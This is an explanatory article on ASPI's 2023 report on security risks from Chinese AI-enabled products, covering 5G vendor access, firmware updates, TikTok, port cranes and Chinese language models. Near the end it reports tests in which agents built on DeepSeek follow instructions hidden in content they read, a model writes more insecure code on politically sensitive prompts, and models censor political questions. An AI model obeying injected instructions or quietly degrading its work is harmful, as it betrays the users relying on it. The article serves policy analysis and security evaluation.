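# "De-risking authoritarian AI": the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's 2023 report on Chinese AI-enabled products

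## What is the report, and where did it come from?

*De-risking authoritarian AI: A balanced approach to protecting our digital ecosystems* is a policy report by Simeon Gilding, a former senior official of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published it on 27 July 2023. The report covers AI-enabled products and services, meaning those that rely on AI to do part of their work, such as cameras, drones, port cranes and video apps. Companies in the People's Republic of China (PRC) make many of these, often well and cheaply. Gilding asks what democracies should do about the risk that the Chinese government could use them for espionage or sabotage.

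He set out his answer in *De-risking authoritarian AI* (2023), a companion article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. He argues that banning all Chinese AI-enabled technology would be very costly and disruptive, because businesses and researchers in democracies get cheaper services, better products and scientific results from it. He says governments should instead audit the systems they depend on, have a red team (specialists who act as attackers) test the worrying ones, and regulate those that prove high-risk. Regulation could mean a general ban, a ban on government use or something milder, and in many cases public education might be enough on its own. He calls this approach "anxious but selective".

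### ASPI and its funding

The Australian government founded ASPI in 2001 and owns it outright. The defence minister appoints its governing council, which includes a nominee of the leader of the opposition, according to ASPI's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2024). ASPI's charter tasks it with giving the government an alternative source of advice on defence and strategy, and with informing public debate. It had 67 staff in June 2024. Gilding's report was one of 32 publications it produced in 2023-24.

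Most of ASPI's money comes from the Australian government. ASPI took in A$12.2 million in the financial year that began in July 2023 (ASPI, 2025). The Department of Defence's core grant supplied 32.8% of this and other federal agencies 28.8%. Overseas governments contributed 14.1%, mostly from the US State Department. ASD paid about A$180,000 for research, training and a corporate partnership. ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) records revenue of A$14.3 million for the following year. Defence grants made up about 45% of that, including A$2.5 million for an office in Washington DC.

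Some of these funders stand to gain when governments exclude Chinese suppliers. Cisco Systems, an American maker of network equipment that competes with China's Huawei, gave A$100,000 in 2024–25 for an ASPI project on high-risk vendors in the Asia-Pacific, meaning suppliers that a foreign government could direct to act against their customers' country. That payment came after Gilding's report had appeared and funded other work. Chinese commentators criticise ASPI much more strongly. Zhang Jingjuan of the news site Guancha.cn, quoted in Asia Times, calls it "a notorious anti-China think tank".

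ASPI defends its independence by pointing to its mixture of funders, its peer review and its publication of funding sources. The government has since decided to change how it funds the institute. Peter Varghese, who reviewed federal funding for strategic policy research in 2024, credited ASPI with groundbreaking analysis, including on China, but recommended that from 2027 it compete for grants instead of receiving direct operational funding. This background doesn't settle whether Gilding's argument is sound, but it does place the report as advice from close to Australia's security establishment. The report's rejection of a general ban, however, fits poorly with a charge of plain hostility to China.

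Gilding had been a senior official in that establishment. An organisation chart from ASD (2019) lists him as deputy director-general for signals intelligence and network operations, one of three officials directly below the agency's head and principal deputy. He was responsible for intercepting foreign communications and for offensive cyber operations, according to the biographical note to Open Forum's *The risk of authoritarian AI*. He worked at ASD until December 2019 and was a senior fellow at ASPI when he wrote the report. A decision about mobile phone networks shaped the report more than any other episode from his time at ASD.

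### The exclusion of Huawei and ZTE

On 23 August 2018 the Australian government barred two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, from the country's fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks without naming either. Morrison and Fifield (2018), in *Government provides 5G security guidance to Australian carriers*, reminded telephone companies that new laws would require them from September to protect their networks against unauthorised access and interference. The two ministers warned that a carrier might fail in that duty if it involved vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. CIO's *Huawei, ZTE banned from Australian 5G rollouts* reported that Huawei then announced the government had told it that both companies were banned.

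The policy was still in place in May 2025, when the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), the federal office that oversees the rules, issued guidance that restated the 2018 position and still listed no vendors or countries. It conceded that some exposure to foreign direction may be unavoidable, since a few suppliers dominate the market for certain components. Protectionism is a weak explanation for the decision. The scholarly article *5G and national security after Australia's telecom sector security review* points out that the countries imposing such restrictions have no domestic suppliers to protect.

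Huawei was already a major supplier of Australia's 4G equipment, but 5G was treated differently because of how mobile networks are laid out. A network's core handles the sensitive work of deciding who may connect, checking identities, routing calls and data, and billing. Its edge consists of the radios and other equipment that link handsets to the core. In generations before 5G, the two were physically and logically separate, so a government could tolerate a high-risk vendor by confining it to the edge.

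5G gradually removes that option. Its functions run as software in a shared cloud environment, and operators can place each one wherever it works best. A self-driving car or a remote surgical tool needs a very fast response, so sensitive processing has to happen near the customer, at what used to be the edge of the network. Two months after the decision, Mike Burgess, then head of ASD, told an ASPI dinner that a potential threat anywhere in a 5G network would be a threat to all of it, and that he had therefore advised the government to keep high-risk vendors out entirely (Burgess 2018, *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*).

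### The ASD exercise

In January 2020, soon after leaving ASD, Gilding described how the agency had arrived at this advice in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020). He had been on the team that worked on the problem. The team started as a defender would, by trying to design safeguards that would let the government trust its 5G networks even with a high-risk vendor inside them. It drew up pages of measures but concluded that they would not stop a sophisticated state.

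Then its members reversed the question. They asked what ASD could do if it had powers like those in China's 2017 intelligence law and could direct a company that supplied 5G equipment to another country, and whether anyone could prevent it. They decided that they "could be awesome" and that no one would know. If somebody did find out, ASD could plausibly deny everything, and by then the target country would have spent billions on equipment it could not easily replace, in effect paying to build a platform for ASD's operations against it.

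The reasoning is that a vendor can get into a network more easily than a hacker can. Hackers ordinarily have to find a software flaw and build a tool to exploit it, and they often have to chain several such tools together. Flaws are scarce, many are specific to one network, and defenders keep fixing them. A vendor already has access to the network because it has to maintain its equipment. Inspecting the vendor's code doesn't help much, because the next update may replace the code that the inspectors approved. Gilding also doubts that even security-cleared supervisors would spot malware from a first-rate intelligence agency while the network was down and customers were complaining.

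The team's judgement in this exercise deserves considerable weight because its members broke into networks for a living. But Gilding does not describe any of the measures they tried, so a reader cannot tell whether a better set might have worked. The ministers wrote that no combination of technical controls would sufficiently reduce the risk, and Burgess gave a similar account, but all three accounts go back to the same advice and should count as one finding. The finding concerns what a vendor's access would allow. Gilding presents no evidence that Huawei had abused its position in Australia, and he stresses that he is worried about the Chinese state's power over the company, not the company itself or the quality of its products.

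Britain was reaching a different answer to the same problem, which prompted the essay. Since 2010 a Huawei-funded centre there had examined the company's equipment for security problems, and witnesses had told a parliamentary inquiry that the country's geography would keep the core and edge of its networks distinct. Gilding found the geography argument baffling. He could also cite the centre's own oversight board, which had reported that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were manageable over the long term.

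His case has a weakness, though, which he partly admits. Carriers could install 5G radios at the edge and leave the rest of the network unchanged, as many were then doing. He dismisses this as a layer cake with one layer, which is more a commercial objection than a security one. He also thinks the gravest danger is loss of service, since encryption can in theory protect the content of messages but cannot keep a network running. Whoever controls the radios at the edge can interrupt service, but he acknowledges that this was already true of 4G, so the disappearing line between core and edge worsened an existing problem. Britain did order Huawei out of its 5G networks in July 2020, but this came after American sanctions had put the company's chip supply in doubt, so the reversal did little to settle the technical argument.

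### From 5G to AI-enabled products

In the 2020 essay, Gilding called 5G the first of a series of intrusive technologies in which China had built world-class companies, and named video surveillance, industrial control systems and AI among the others. The 2023 report returns to that series, and much of its method comes from the earlier work. Its red team turns the ASD exercise into a standing procedure, and Gilding again judges the threat by capability, opportunity and intent. The slogan in his summary of the report, "set a thief to catch a thief", echoes Burgess, who told the 2018 dinner that to catch a thief you need to think like one.

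The two differ on the remedy. On 5G, Gilding gave little weight to arguments about cost. A study by Oxford Economics, commissioned by Huawei, had put the loss to Australia at up to A$12 billion of GDP by 2035. He answered that digital sovereignty was "priceless", and that nobody had produced an independent estimate that allowed for later price rises or the expense of safeguards. In 2023 cost is a main reason for his restraint. He still thinks excluding Chinese vendors from 5G was obviously right, but 5G is a small, easily identified group of products, so the cost of excluding them is limited. AI is in thousands of applications, and he now wants governments to work out where each falls between a national-security threat and "moral panic".

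That distinction was topical in Australia in 2023. On 9 February *The Australian* reported that government departments and agencies had at least 913 cameras, intercoms, entry systems and video recorders from two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua. The devices were at 250 sites, including defence and foreign affairs department buildings, according to the article as reproduced by Senator Paterson (2023), an opposition politician. The United States and Britain had acted against such equipment the previous November. On the day the article appeared, Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the cameras could pose a security risk, and the government promised to remove them, according to DW's *Australia to remove Chinese-made surveillance cameras* (2023). *Purge grows on China-linked CCTV devices* (Whinnett, 2023) reported that by 20 February every department had decided to find and remove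 its devices, before the attorney-general had received formal advice. In early April the government also barred TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from officials' government-issued devices.

The report's title reflects a change in how Western leaders talked about China in 2023. American and European politicians had talked for some years about "decoupling", or separating their economies from China's. In a speech in March 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed "de-risking" instead, and G7 leaders adopted the word at their Hiroshima summit in May. De-risking means reducing specific dangers of trade and technology ties without cutting the ties altogether. Gilding uses the word in this sense, writing in The Strategist that the aim is to protect democracies' digital systems and "not to economically decouple from China".

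Of the Chinese technologies he thinks need scrutiny, he concentrates on products and services, often physical infrastructure, that expose a country to espionage and sabotage. He mostly leaves out covert influence on public opinion, and discusses TikTok mainly as a possible route for spying. He treats large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a future threat. Those priorities were reasonable in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was eight months old, but they have become outdated faster than the rest of the report.

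*De-Risking Authoritarian AI* has six sections, five of which the abstract describes. Gilding begins with how far democracies already depend on AI-enabled products. The second section covers China's efforts to export these products along with its model of digital authoritarianism, the PRC laws that compel technology companies to cooperate with the state, and three example products. It also explains why India is particularly exposed. The third compares two democratic responses: American measures against Chinese technology, and the European Union's draft regulation to protect citizens' rights from harmful uses of AI. The fourth presents the framework for sorting and managing the risks, and the last covers complementary efforts to protect democracies' digital systems.

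## Why does the report see Chinese AI-enabled products as a security risk?

Gilding's argument in The Strategist has three premises. The Chinese government has the capability to misuse Chinese companies' products because it can compel those companies to follow its directions. It has the opportunity because the products are already in democracies' homes, workplaces and essential services. And it has shown malign intent towards those democracies. Gilding (2020) applied the same test to Huawei in *5G Systems and Strategic Choices*, a reprint of his 5G essay, and described the test as the way an intelligence professional looks at risk.

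The argument depends on all three premises. A hostile government has no access to exploit if its companies sell nothing abroad, and a friendly government has little reason to exploit the access it has. Even together, the premises show only that an attack is possible and that someone may want to carry it out. They can be true even if no one has misused a product, so a vendor's clean record doesn't refute them.

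### Updates as a channel of access

A networked camera, unlike a machine with no internet connection, stays under its maker's control after the buyer installs it. From time to time it checks the maker's server for new firmware, the software that runs the device. Before installing an update, it typically verifies a digital signature, which the maker creates with a secret key. A valid signature proves that the update came from the maker and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show what the update does. Whoever controls the key can therefore decide, years after the sale, what the camera records, where it sends the footage and whether it works at all.

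An intelligence service that can direct the vendor doesn't need to find a flaw in the camera, because the camera's security check will accept malicious code sent as a vendor update. The vendor can send that code to every device it has sold or to a single customer. Gilding describes the customer as "one update away from being owned". In a later ASPI report, *In whose tech we trust*, Bassi, Gilding and colleagues (2025) call firmware updates the most scalable and least detectable way for a hostile state to manipulate a device through its vendor. They also list other routes, including remote maintenance and management through the vendor's cloud. Buyers can't simply switch updates off, because updates also fix flaws that ordinary criminals could exploit.

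This is why Gilding puts more weight on a company's nationality than on where its products are assembled. India requires some foreign telecom suppliers to use fewer Chinese components as a condition of approval. Bassi and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because China produces up to 80% of the components, and possibly unnecessary, because firmware is the better route for an attacker.

None of this reasoning depends on AI. An internet router without AI has the same update channel, and Giannini, in *Warnings about spying, hacking threat from Chinese AI*, reports that Gilding is concerned about Chinese companies' exposure to their government's security laws, not China's skill at AI. AI does make the channel more valuable. AI-enabled products tend to collect a lot of data, such as video, speech and location. They also make decisions that nobody checks individually, so tampering could easily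 pass for an ordinary error. Gilding hints at this when he writes of the "many invisible decisions" that AI systems make about people's health, safety and wealth. Still, despite the report's title, most of its argument is about connected devices and who controls them.

### Why China

Gilding mainly cites China's record of hacking as evidence of intent. In 2020 he wrote that the Communist Party had destroyed trust through "its scaled and indiscriminate hacking of foreign networks" and its determination to control Chinese technology companies. Bassi and colleagues also cite economic coercion and operations against other countries' critical infrastructure, including several intrusions into India's electricity system that became known in 2021 and 2022, after Indian and Chinese troops fought on the border.

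That record is good evidence of hostile purpose but weaker evidence about vendors, because a state that can break in from outside may not need them. Gilding's reply, drawn from the ASD exercise, is that going through a vendor takes far fewer resources than hacking. Intent can also change while equipment is still in use. A government that buys cameras or turbines today will still have them in ten years, when relations with China may be much worse.

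In a passage quoted by the technology news site The Register, the report describes China as "a technology superpower with global capacity and ambitions" and a major exporter of effective, competitively priced AI products. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also authoritarian and hostile to democracies, but they lack China's opportunity to cause harm through such products because few democracies depend on theirs.

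Gilding sorts the Chinese technologies that need scrutiny into three categories: products and services that expose a country to espionage or sabotage, on which the report concentrates; technology for covert foreign influence, with TikTok as the main example; and large language models and other generative AI. The categories overlap. TikTok belongs in two of them because it collects data and chooses what people watch, and a language model can belong in all three.

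### Why AI is harder to handle than 5G

According to The Register, Gilding argued that AI-enabled products present "perhaps an even greater risk than 5G". His own summary makes the narrower claim that the problem is more subtle and complex than 5G. Telecom networks carry the traffic of every other digital technology, so an attacker who controls them can reach almost everything else. That makes them worth protecting despite the economic and political drawbacks, which are limited because there are few 5G products.

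Nobody could draw up such a list for AI. A ban on Chinese AI-enabled technology would cover translation apps and robot vacuum cleaners as well as port cranes, and it would grow whenever a manufacturer added AI to an existing product. Its cost would have no obvious limit. Much of that money would buy little security, because intelligence operations take time and effort that most of these products wouldn't justify. Gilding therefore has to identify the few AI products that matter, whereas he could argue that every part of a 5G network did.

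### India's greater exposure

"De-risking authoritarian AI" argues that the threat is more immediate the closer a country is to China. Gilding writes that Japan and South Korea should be vigilant, "but India even more so", for two reasons. India is still industrialising, so effective and cheap Chinese equipment will be a tempting first choice for its critical infrastructure. It also shares a disputed border with a nuclear-armed China. He suggests that India might therefore regulate products that other democracies would tolerate.

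India had already excluded Chinese vendors from its 5G networks and begun banning Chinese apps in 2020, and by February 2025 it had banned well over 600 apps, according to Bassi and colleagues. Since the report appeared, it has also limited the solar panels in government-funded projects to an approved list and required internet-connected surveillance cameras to pass tests in government laboratories. But Chinese firms supply more than 80% of India's market for connected devices, its power stations rely heavily on Chinese generators and turbines, and Indian manufacturers cannot yet replace the Chinese devices or power equipment.

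Gilding's first reason works against his recommendation, because the low prices that leave India exposed also make a stricter threshold hard to afford. India's motives are also mixed, since its restrictions on cameras and solar panels serve a long-standing policy of building up domestic industry.

### Could a Chinese company refuse?

Much of the argument depends on the premise that the PRC can compel its companies, which is usually the premise people examine least. People most often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Colin Hawes (2022), a law scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, doubts that the matter is so simple. He examined four grounds for suspecting Huawei that a US congressional committee set out in 2012, and found the evidence "surprisingly thin" on all of them.

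The committee had questioned who really owned Huawei. Hawes answers that employees hold almost 99% of the shares through a union fund and elect 115 representatives, who choose the board. The committee had also treated the Communist Party branch inside the company as a means of state control. Hawes cites research showing that owners of private firms usually run these branches for their own benefit. In a 2010 survey, almost 70% of the entrepreneurs who belonged to the party were also the party secretaries of their own firms. His own research found that the number of private firms with party committees fell by about 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019.

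He traces the committee's case on military links to a 2005 report by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, whose only named source was a magazine article from 2000. As for espionage, Britain examined Huawei's equipment for years and found many defects, but its National Cyber Security Centre said in 2019 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

Hawes then rejects the view that the party can simply compel companies to comply, citing Gilding's 5G essay as an example. He writes that Chinese companies, both private and state-owned, regularly resist party policies and orders that threaten their commercial interests. They can do this partly because corruption and factional fighting weaken the party and its security services, and partly because companies often have officials under their influence. A large exporter that helped with espionage would risk its whole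 business if customers found out.

Hawes's argument usefully corrects the view that Chinese companies simply obey the state, but it doesn't refute Gilding's premise. Hawes does not analyse the wording of the Intelligence Law or say what a company could do if it received an order under it. A firm that ignores party study sessions, or puts profit ahead of an environmental campaign, might still help the security services with a secret operation. Hawes also concedes that Huawei must keep its employees from challenging the party's rule, and that excluding the company from 5G may be prudent.

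Gilding anticipated the objection in 2020, when he wrote that it was "simply not reasonable to expect that Huawei would refuse a direction", especially one backed by law. His point concerns the party's political power as much as any statute, so a favourable reading of the statute would not reassure him. The 2025 ASPI report also treats the law as only the visible part of the problem, and concludes that customers can't assume Chinese vendors will act purely as businesses. This claim is more modest than saying that vendors will always obey, and much easier to defend.

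Compulsion may not even be necessary, as a case Hawes discusses suggests. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians had installed a malicious update on a major Australian carrier's network in 2012. The code supposedly sent information to China for a few days and then deleted itself. Hawes gives good reasons to doubt the story. Investigators arrived too late to see the whole program and had to rely on informants and intercepted conversations. Two of Australia's three main carriers denied any breach, and the third had never installed Huawei equipment. He also notes that the reporters found no evidence that Huawei's leaders were involved or aware. That helps clear the company, but a vendor infiltrated by spies is as dangerous to its customers as one that cooperates with them.

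Hawes also points out that Western governments claim access to companies' systems, which is a difficulty for Gilding's framework. Australia passed a law in 2018 that can require technology companies to help its agencies access encrypted data. By Gilding's test, the United States and its allies have both capability and opportunity, so only intent separates their suppliers from China's. An Australian official will have little difficulty making that judgement, but a government outside the American alliance system might reach a different one and would then have to apply the test to American products too.

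### Language models, the threat the report left for later

When Gilding called language models a future threat, Chinese ones had little presence abroad, but that has changed. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. One of them, Zhipu, released a model in February 2026 that scored just behind the leading American models of the time on popular coding tests. The developers charge much less than their American competitors and let anyone download the models.

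How much of Gilding's argument applies to a chatbot depends on where the model runs. If people use it on the developer's own service, every question goes to the developer's servers. The developer can read the questions, change the model overnight or cut the user off. This gives it more control than an update channel would, because the whole product stays on its servers. If the developer is Chinese, all three of Gilding's premises apply as they would to a camera.

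The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so users can run their own copies. When they do so on their own machines, the developer can no longer see their questions or alter the model, and a new version arrives only if they install it. This removes the supplier's update channel, and with it the most direct means of espionage and sabotage, but whatever the developer trained into the model is still there.

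In *The party's AI*, another ASPI report, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked for political censorship of this kind. They asked models to describe 200 images, most of them on sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and to explain each image's likely meaning. They wrote the prompts in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. They tested four Chinese models, two of them through both American and Singaporean providers, and one model each from OpenAI and Google, making eight set-ups in total.

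The Chinese models censored more than the American ones. They refused more often when accessed through the Singaporean providers, but they also refused through American providers, so the researchers concluded that some of the censorship is in the models themselves. Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of this, and its answers about Tiananmen changed most when the prompt was in Chinese. DeepSeek's model was harder to judge because it was small and may not have recognised what the pictures showed.

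The test results call for some caution because the researchers told each model its own name and developer, which may have made it behave more like an official product than it would for an ordinary user. OpenAI's model also moderated its answers to sensitive images, so caution about politics is not unique to Chinese models. The difference between the countries is still clear, and Chinese regulation could readily explain it. Ryan and colleagues report that a national standard from 2025 requires a model to decline at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5% of harmless ones. An accompanying test set classes a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation.

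The state uses these rules to direct its companies publicly, and the companies largely comply, which fits poorly with Hawes's emphasis on resistance. But a company would lose much less by obeying a content rule than by sabotaging a customer.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced more precise figures by running models on machines outside their developers' control. It asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how much of the party's line the answers repeated. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese and 0.9% in English, and a version from four months later scored 25.7% and 15.9%. In English, the earlier version therefore repeated less of the party's line than the American models did. CNAS concludes that ideological alignment is deepening with every new model.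 Two versions from one developer are weak evidence for that, but they show that the slant remains when the user runs the model privately.

CAISI also tested agents, systems in which a model acts for its user, such as by reading and sending email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on American models, and running the model locally does not fix this. But any criminal can exploit the weakness, so it has more to do with poor security than with the Chinese government's power over DeepSeek.

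In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request for code mentioned subjects that the party probably considers sensitive. Here too, the behaviour could be deliberate sabotage, but it could just as well be an accidental side effect of political training.

CNAS argues that such models can spread ideology, vulnerabilities and dependence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, Gilding's test suits them poorly, because it depends on whether a government intends to act and can reach the product after the sale. A red team looking for espionage and sabotage might well clear a downloaded model without checking its answers about Tiananmen or Taiwan.

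## How does the three-step framework work, and where is it weak?

Gilding's framework filters products in three steps. The audit identifies the systems that would do the most harm if they failed or were misused, the red team examines those whose risk is unclear, and governments regulate the ones that turn out to be dangerous. Most products should drop out early, at little cost.

### From audit to regulation

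In the audit Gilding describes in The Strategist, officials ask how widely a country uses a system and how critical it is. His definition of criticality covers democratic processes, open markets, freedom of speech and the rule of law, as well as essential services and public health and safety. Officials also ask how much people depend on the system and what could replace it if it were compromised or stopped working. A few controllers that keep a city's water running may be far more critical than robot vacuum cleaners in millions of homes, which people could easily do without for a week.

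Gilding thinks the risk of putting Chinese technology into sensitive places such as government infrastructure is obvious, so the cameras that Australian departments were removing in 2023 could have been regulated without further study. The red team would examine the unclear cases. Its members would have experience in intelligence operations, cybersecurity and perhaps military planning, and would work with specialists in the product. They would start with privileged access to the system, much like its vendor's, and work out what they could do with that access.

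Effort matters at this point because some targets are more worth an intelligence operation than others. An intelligence service that takes over a camera in a suburban shop gains only a view of that shop, but the same effort spent on equipment that every port uses could give it some control over a country's trade. People who have run such operations can judge which targets a rival would think worthwhile, which an ordinary security test doesn't measure.

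Gilding suggests several measures for systems that prove high-risk. The mildest is public education, such as Britain's National Protective Security Authority provides. Governments could also require technical safeguards, or arrange redundancy so that no single supplier's failure is disastrous. Beyond that, they could ban government purchase or use, exclude Chinese technology from some parts of a network, or prohibit it altogether.

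Two of these measures are hard to reconcile with what he wrote about 5G. Excluding a vendor from part of a network works only if that part stays separate from the rest, and he had argued that in 5G it would not. He had also scorned the idea of diluting risk. Discussing a 35% limit on Huawei's share of British networks, he asked in The Strategist whether the limit wasn't an admission that security controls might not fully deal with the danger. The limit was such an admission, but a selective policy has to accept some remaining risk. Redundancy also protects against less than the list suggests, because a second supplier can keep a service running after sabotage but can't stop the first from copying data.

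### TikTok

Gilding applies the red-team and regulation steps to TikTok himself, but the audit here is an illustration. Australian officials would probably find that many people use the app and that no essential service relies on it. Viewers could quickly switch to other video apps, although people who earn a living on TikTok could not. The app would rank much higher for its effect on democratic processes and freedom of speech, because it determines what a very large audience sees.

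In The Strategist, Gilding writes that PRC agencies can access TikTok's data, which reportedly reveal a user's location. He concludes that military and government officials obviously shouldn't use the app and that journalists should think carefully about doing so. For everyone else, he would have the red team test whether it could use the app to get into connected phones and computer systems and plant spyware there. He would also ask what safeguards could keep the team from reaching data on those systems.

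That is difficult for an app, because Apple's and Google's phone software confines each app to its own area and makes it ask permission to use the camera, contacts or location. To plant malware elsewhere on the phone, the team would need a flaw in the phone's software. Tools of this kind are scarce, and vendor access makes them unnecessary in a 5G network.

Gilding finds the purely technical case for an outright ban "a bit murky". He would consider one if the team found serious vulnerabilities that nobody could mitigate. Until then, his reasoning supports a ban for officials and advice for some others, which was close to Australian policy when he wrote.

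However, the red team's questions don't cover every risk considered in the audit. TikTok would be included in the audit mainly because of its influence on public debate, but the red team's questions are about malware and data. The team could give reassuring answers to all of them without addressing the main concern. Gilding chose to examine the app only for espionage and sabotage, although his audit criteria are broader. Freedom of speech is also a reason both for and against banning TikTok, since a ban would close a place where people speak.

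### Ship-to-shore cranes

Gilding mentions port cranes only once in his summary. He writes that Chinese cameras and drones in sensitive places are a legitimate concern, but that "crippling supply chains through accessing ship-to-shore cranes would be devastating". The three steps that follow are an illustration based on American evidence, not Gilding's own analysis.

Ship-to-shore cranes move containers between ships and the quay. The Chinese company Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC) has 70% of the world market and built 80% of the cranes in American ports, according to *Chinese Technology Influence in U.S. Seaports* (2023) by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ZPMC's cranes also stand in ten of the commercial ports that the Department of Defense has designated for military deployments. Designated ports may have to make room for the military at 48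 hours' notice. American ports handled 41% of the country's international trade by value in 2021. An audit would put cranes near the top on scale, criticality and dependence.

However, the United States had not finished such an audit. In December 2023, MITRE was still recommending a complete inventory of ZPMC cranes and a search for other Chinese equipment in seaports.

In 2020, MITRE had already done something close to the red team's work. Its analysts used their knowledge of how attackers behave to identify feasible ways to reach and disrupt cranes remotely. They found that the manufacturer could add or alter components while building, shipping or installing a crane. Ports needed tighter control over connections to the cranes, and more spares and backups to recover from an attack. But the analysts had not identified specific threats, and MITRE states that there is "no concrete evidence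 that ZPMC cranes can be exploited". A feasible scenario is weaker evidence than a demonstration on a working crane, which a red team with the vendor's access could attempt.

Cranes could also be used for espionage, because their sensors could record which containers carry military cargo. According to news reports, FBI agents found intelligence-gathering equipment in 2021 when they searched a ship delivering four ZPMC cranes to Baltimore. But the reports relied on unnamed sources and placed the equipment on the ship, not in the cranes.

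In September 2024 a joint inquiry by two committees of the House of Representatives reported that some ZPMC cranes carried cellular modems that the ports' contracts did not cover. It also reported that ZPMC had repeatedly sought remote access to its cranes. A cellular modem can connect a crane to the outside world, bypassing the port's defences. Manufacturers also use remote connections for maintenance, so the finding is good evidence that ZPMC had an opportunity to attack, but not that it did.

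For the regulation step, MITRE describes four courses of action: leave things as they are, make the Chinese technology secure, buy no more of it, or remove all of it. It recommends further analysis before choosing among them. It initially found that other suppliers' cranes offer comparable capability, but it had not yet assessed what removal would cost. A government that shared Gilding's dislike of disruption would probably secure its existing cranes, stock spare parts and favour other suppliers as the cranes wore out.

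The worst case should be given somewhat less weight, because an attack that halted American ports would also hold up Chinese exports and wreck ZPMC's business abroad. Such an attack is therefore most plausible during a war or just before one. The framework ranks dangers by the harm they would do and the effort an operation would take, but it has no step for judging when China would want to carry one out.

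### The American and European models

Gilding compares his framework with the RESTRICT Act, a US Senate bill with sponsors from both parties (BillTrack50, 2023). The bill would have let the secretary of commerce review, and if necessary block, dealings in information technology with links to China and other countries that Washington regards as adversaries. Gilding writes that his intent is similar but that he wants to pick out the most serious threats. FastDemocracy's *RESTRICT Act* (2023) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to a committee on 7 March 2023, with no action after that. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

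Gilding's report also discusses the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft and became law in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, places strict duties on high-risk uses and leaves most others alone. The same duties apply to a face-recognition system whether it comes from China or Sweden. This protects people from careless or oppressive uses of AI, but it does little about Gilding's concern, because a vendor could meet every duty and later obey a secret order. His framework starts with the supplier's country, as the American bill did, and then ranks products largely by use, as the Act does.

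### Missing thresholds

Gilding doesn't weight the audit's criteria or set the level at which a product goes to the red team or counts as high-risk. The Register quotes his report as suggesting that "perhaps the regulation threshold should be lower for India", but the framework doesn't define a threshold. Two competent teams could therefore rank the same products in opposite orders. A team that cared most about essential services would put cranes ahead of TikTok, but one that cared most about democratic processes might put TikTok first.

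A fixed formula would make judgements about free speech look more precise than they are, and vendors could design products to fall just short of the limit. But a government could at least publish how it had ranked products and why, so that businesses and voters could challenge the result. Without that scrutiny, the framework relies on the officials who run it to stay calm enough to prevent a moral panic.

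The audit is also a large job. *Regulating Chinese-Made CCTV Cameras in Australia*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the 2023 count of Chinese cameras in Australian government agencies came from the opposition's cybersecurity spokesman. Those cameras were visible devices, and officials will find it much harder to count AI-enabled software in private companies, hospitals and ports.

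### Updates and Britain's Huawei centre

A red team can test only the version of a product it has. In 2020, Gilding argued against inspecting Huawei's code because the next update could replace that code. His critics can make the same argument against his own framework, and Britain's experience with Huawei shows how serious the problem is.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had been examining Huawei's equipment in Britain since 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked each year that it was working independently of the company's headquarters. It ended 2019 with 39 staff. That year it completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of whole deployments, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*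 (2020).

Even this effort struggled to keep up with one vendor. Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and Huawei's patches changed large parts of the product, so the centre had to examine different code for each operator. It also had to check that this code matched what the equipment ran. Inspectors read source code, the text that programmers write, but equipment runs machine code that a computer builds from it. Unless the inspectors can show that the two match, which engineers call binary equivalence, the program they approved may not be the one installed. After nine years the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds. Each confirmation still took a special project, because Huawei's normal production process did not provide for it.

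In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks, and British operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one. A supplier could also add such a flaw deliberately through an update.

Huawei did somewhat better the following year. It fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020 and had promised matching code for officially released versions of all its carrier products sold in Britain from that December. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) nevertheless found no overall improvement in software quality.

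Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which directed the technical work, argued in the 2020 report that finding so many defects showed the model was working properly, and that even limited assurance was possible only because Britain understood the defects fairly well. This is a good defence of inspection as a way to find mistakes, but it doesn't answer Gilding's objection about a state that could wait until the inspectors had finished.

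Gilding has a strong reply to the charge that he contradicts himself. His red team assumes that an adversary has the vendor's access and works out what the adversary could do with it, as his ASD colleagues did with 5G. The team doesn't have to certify that the product's code is clean, and the next update won't make its findings obsolete, because that access includes the power to send updates.

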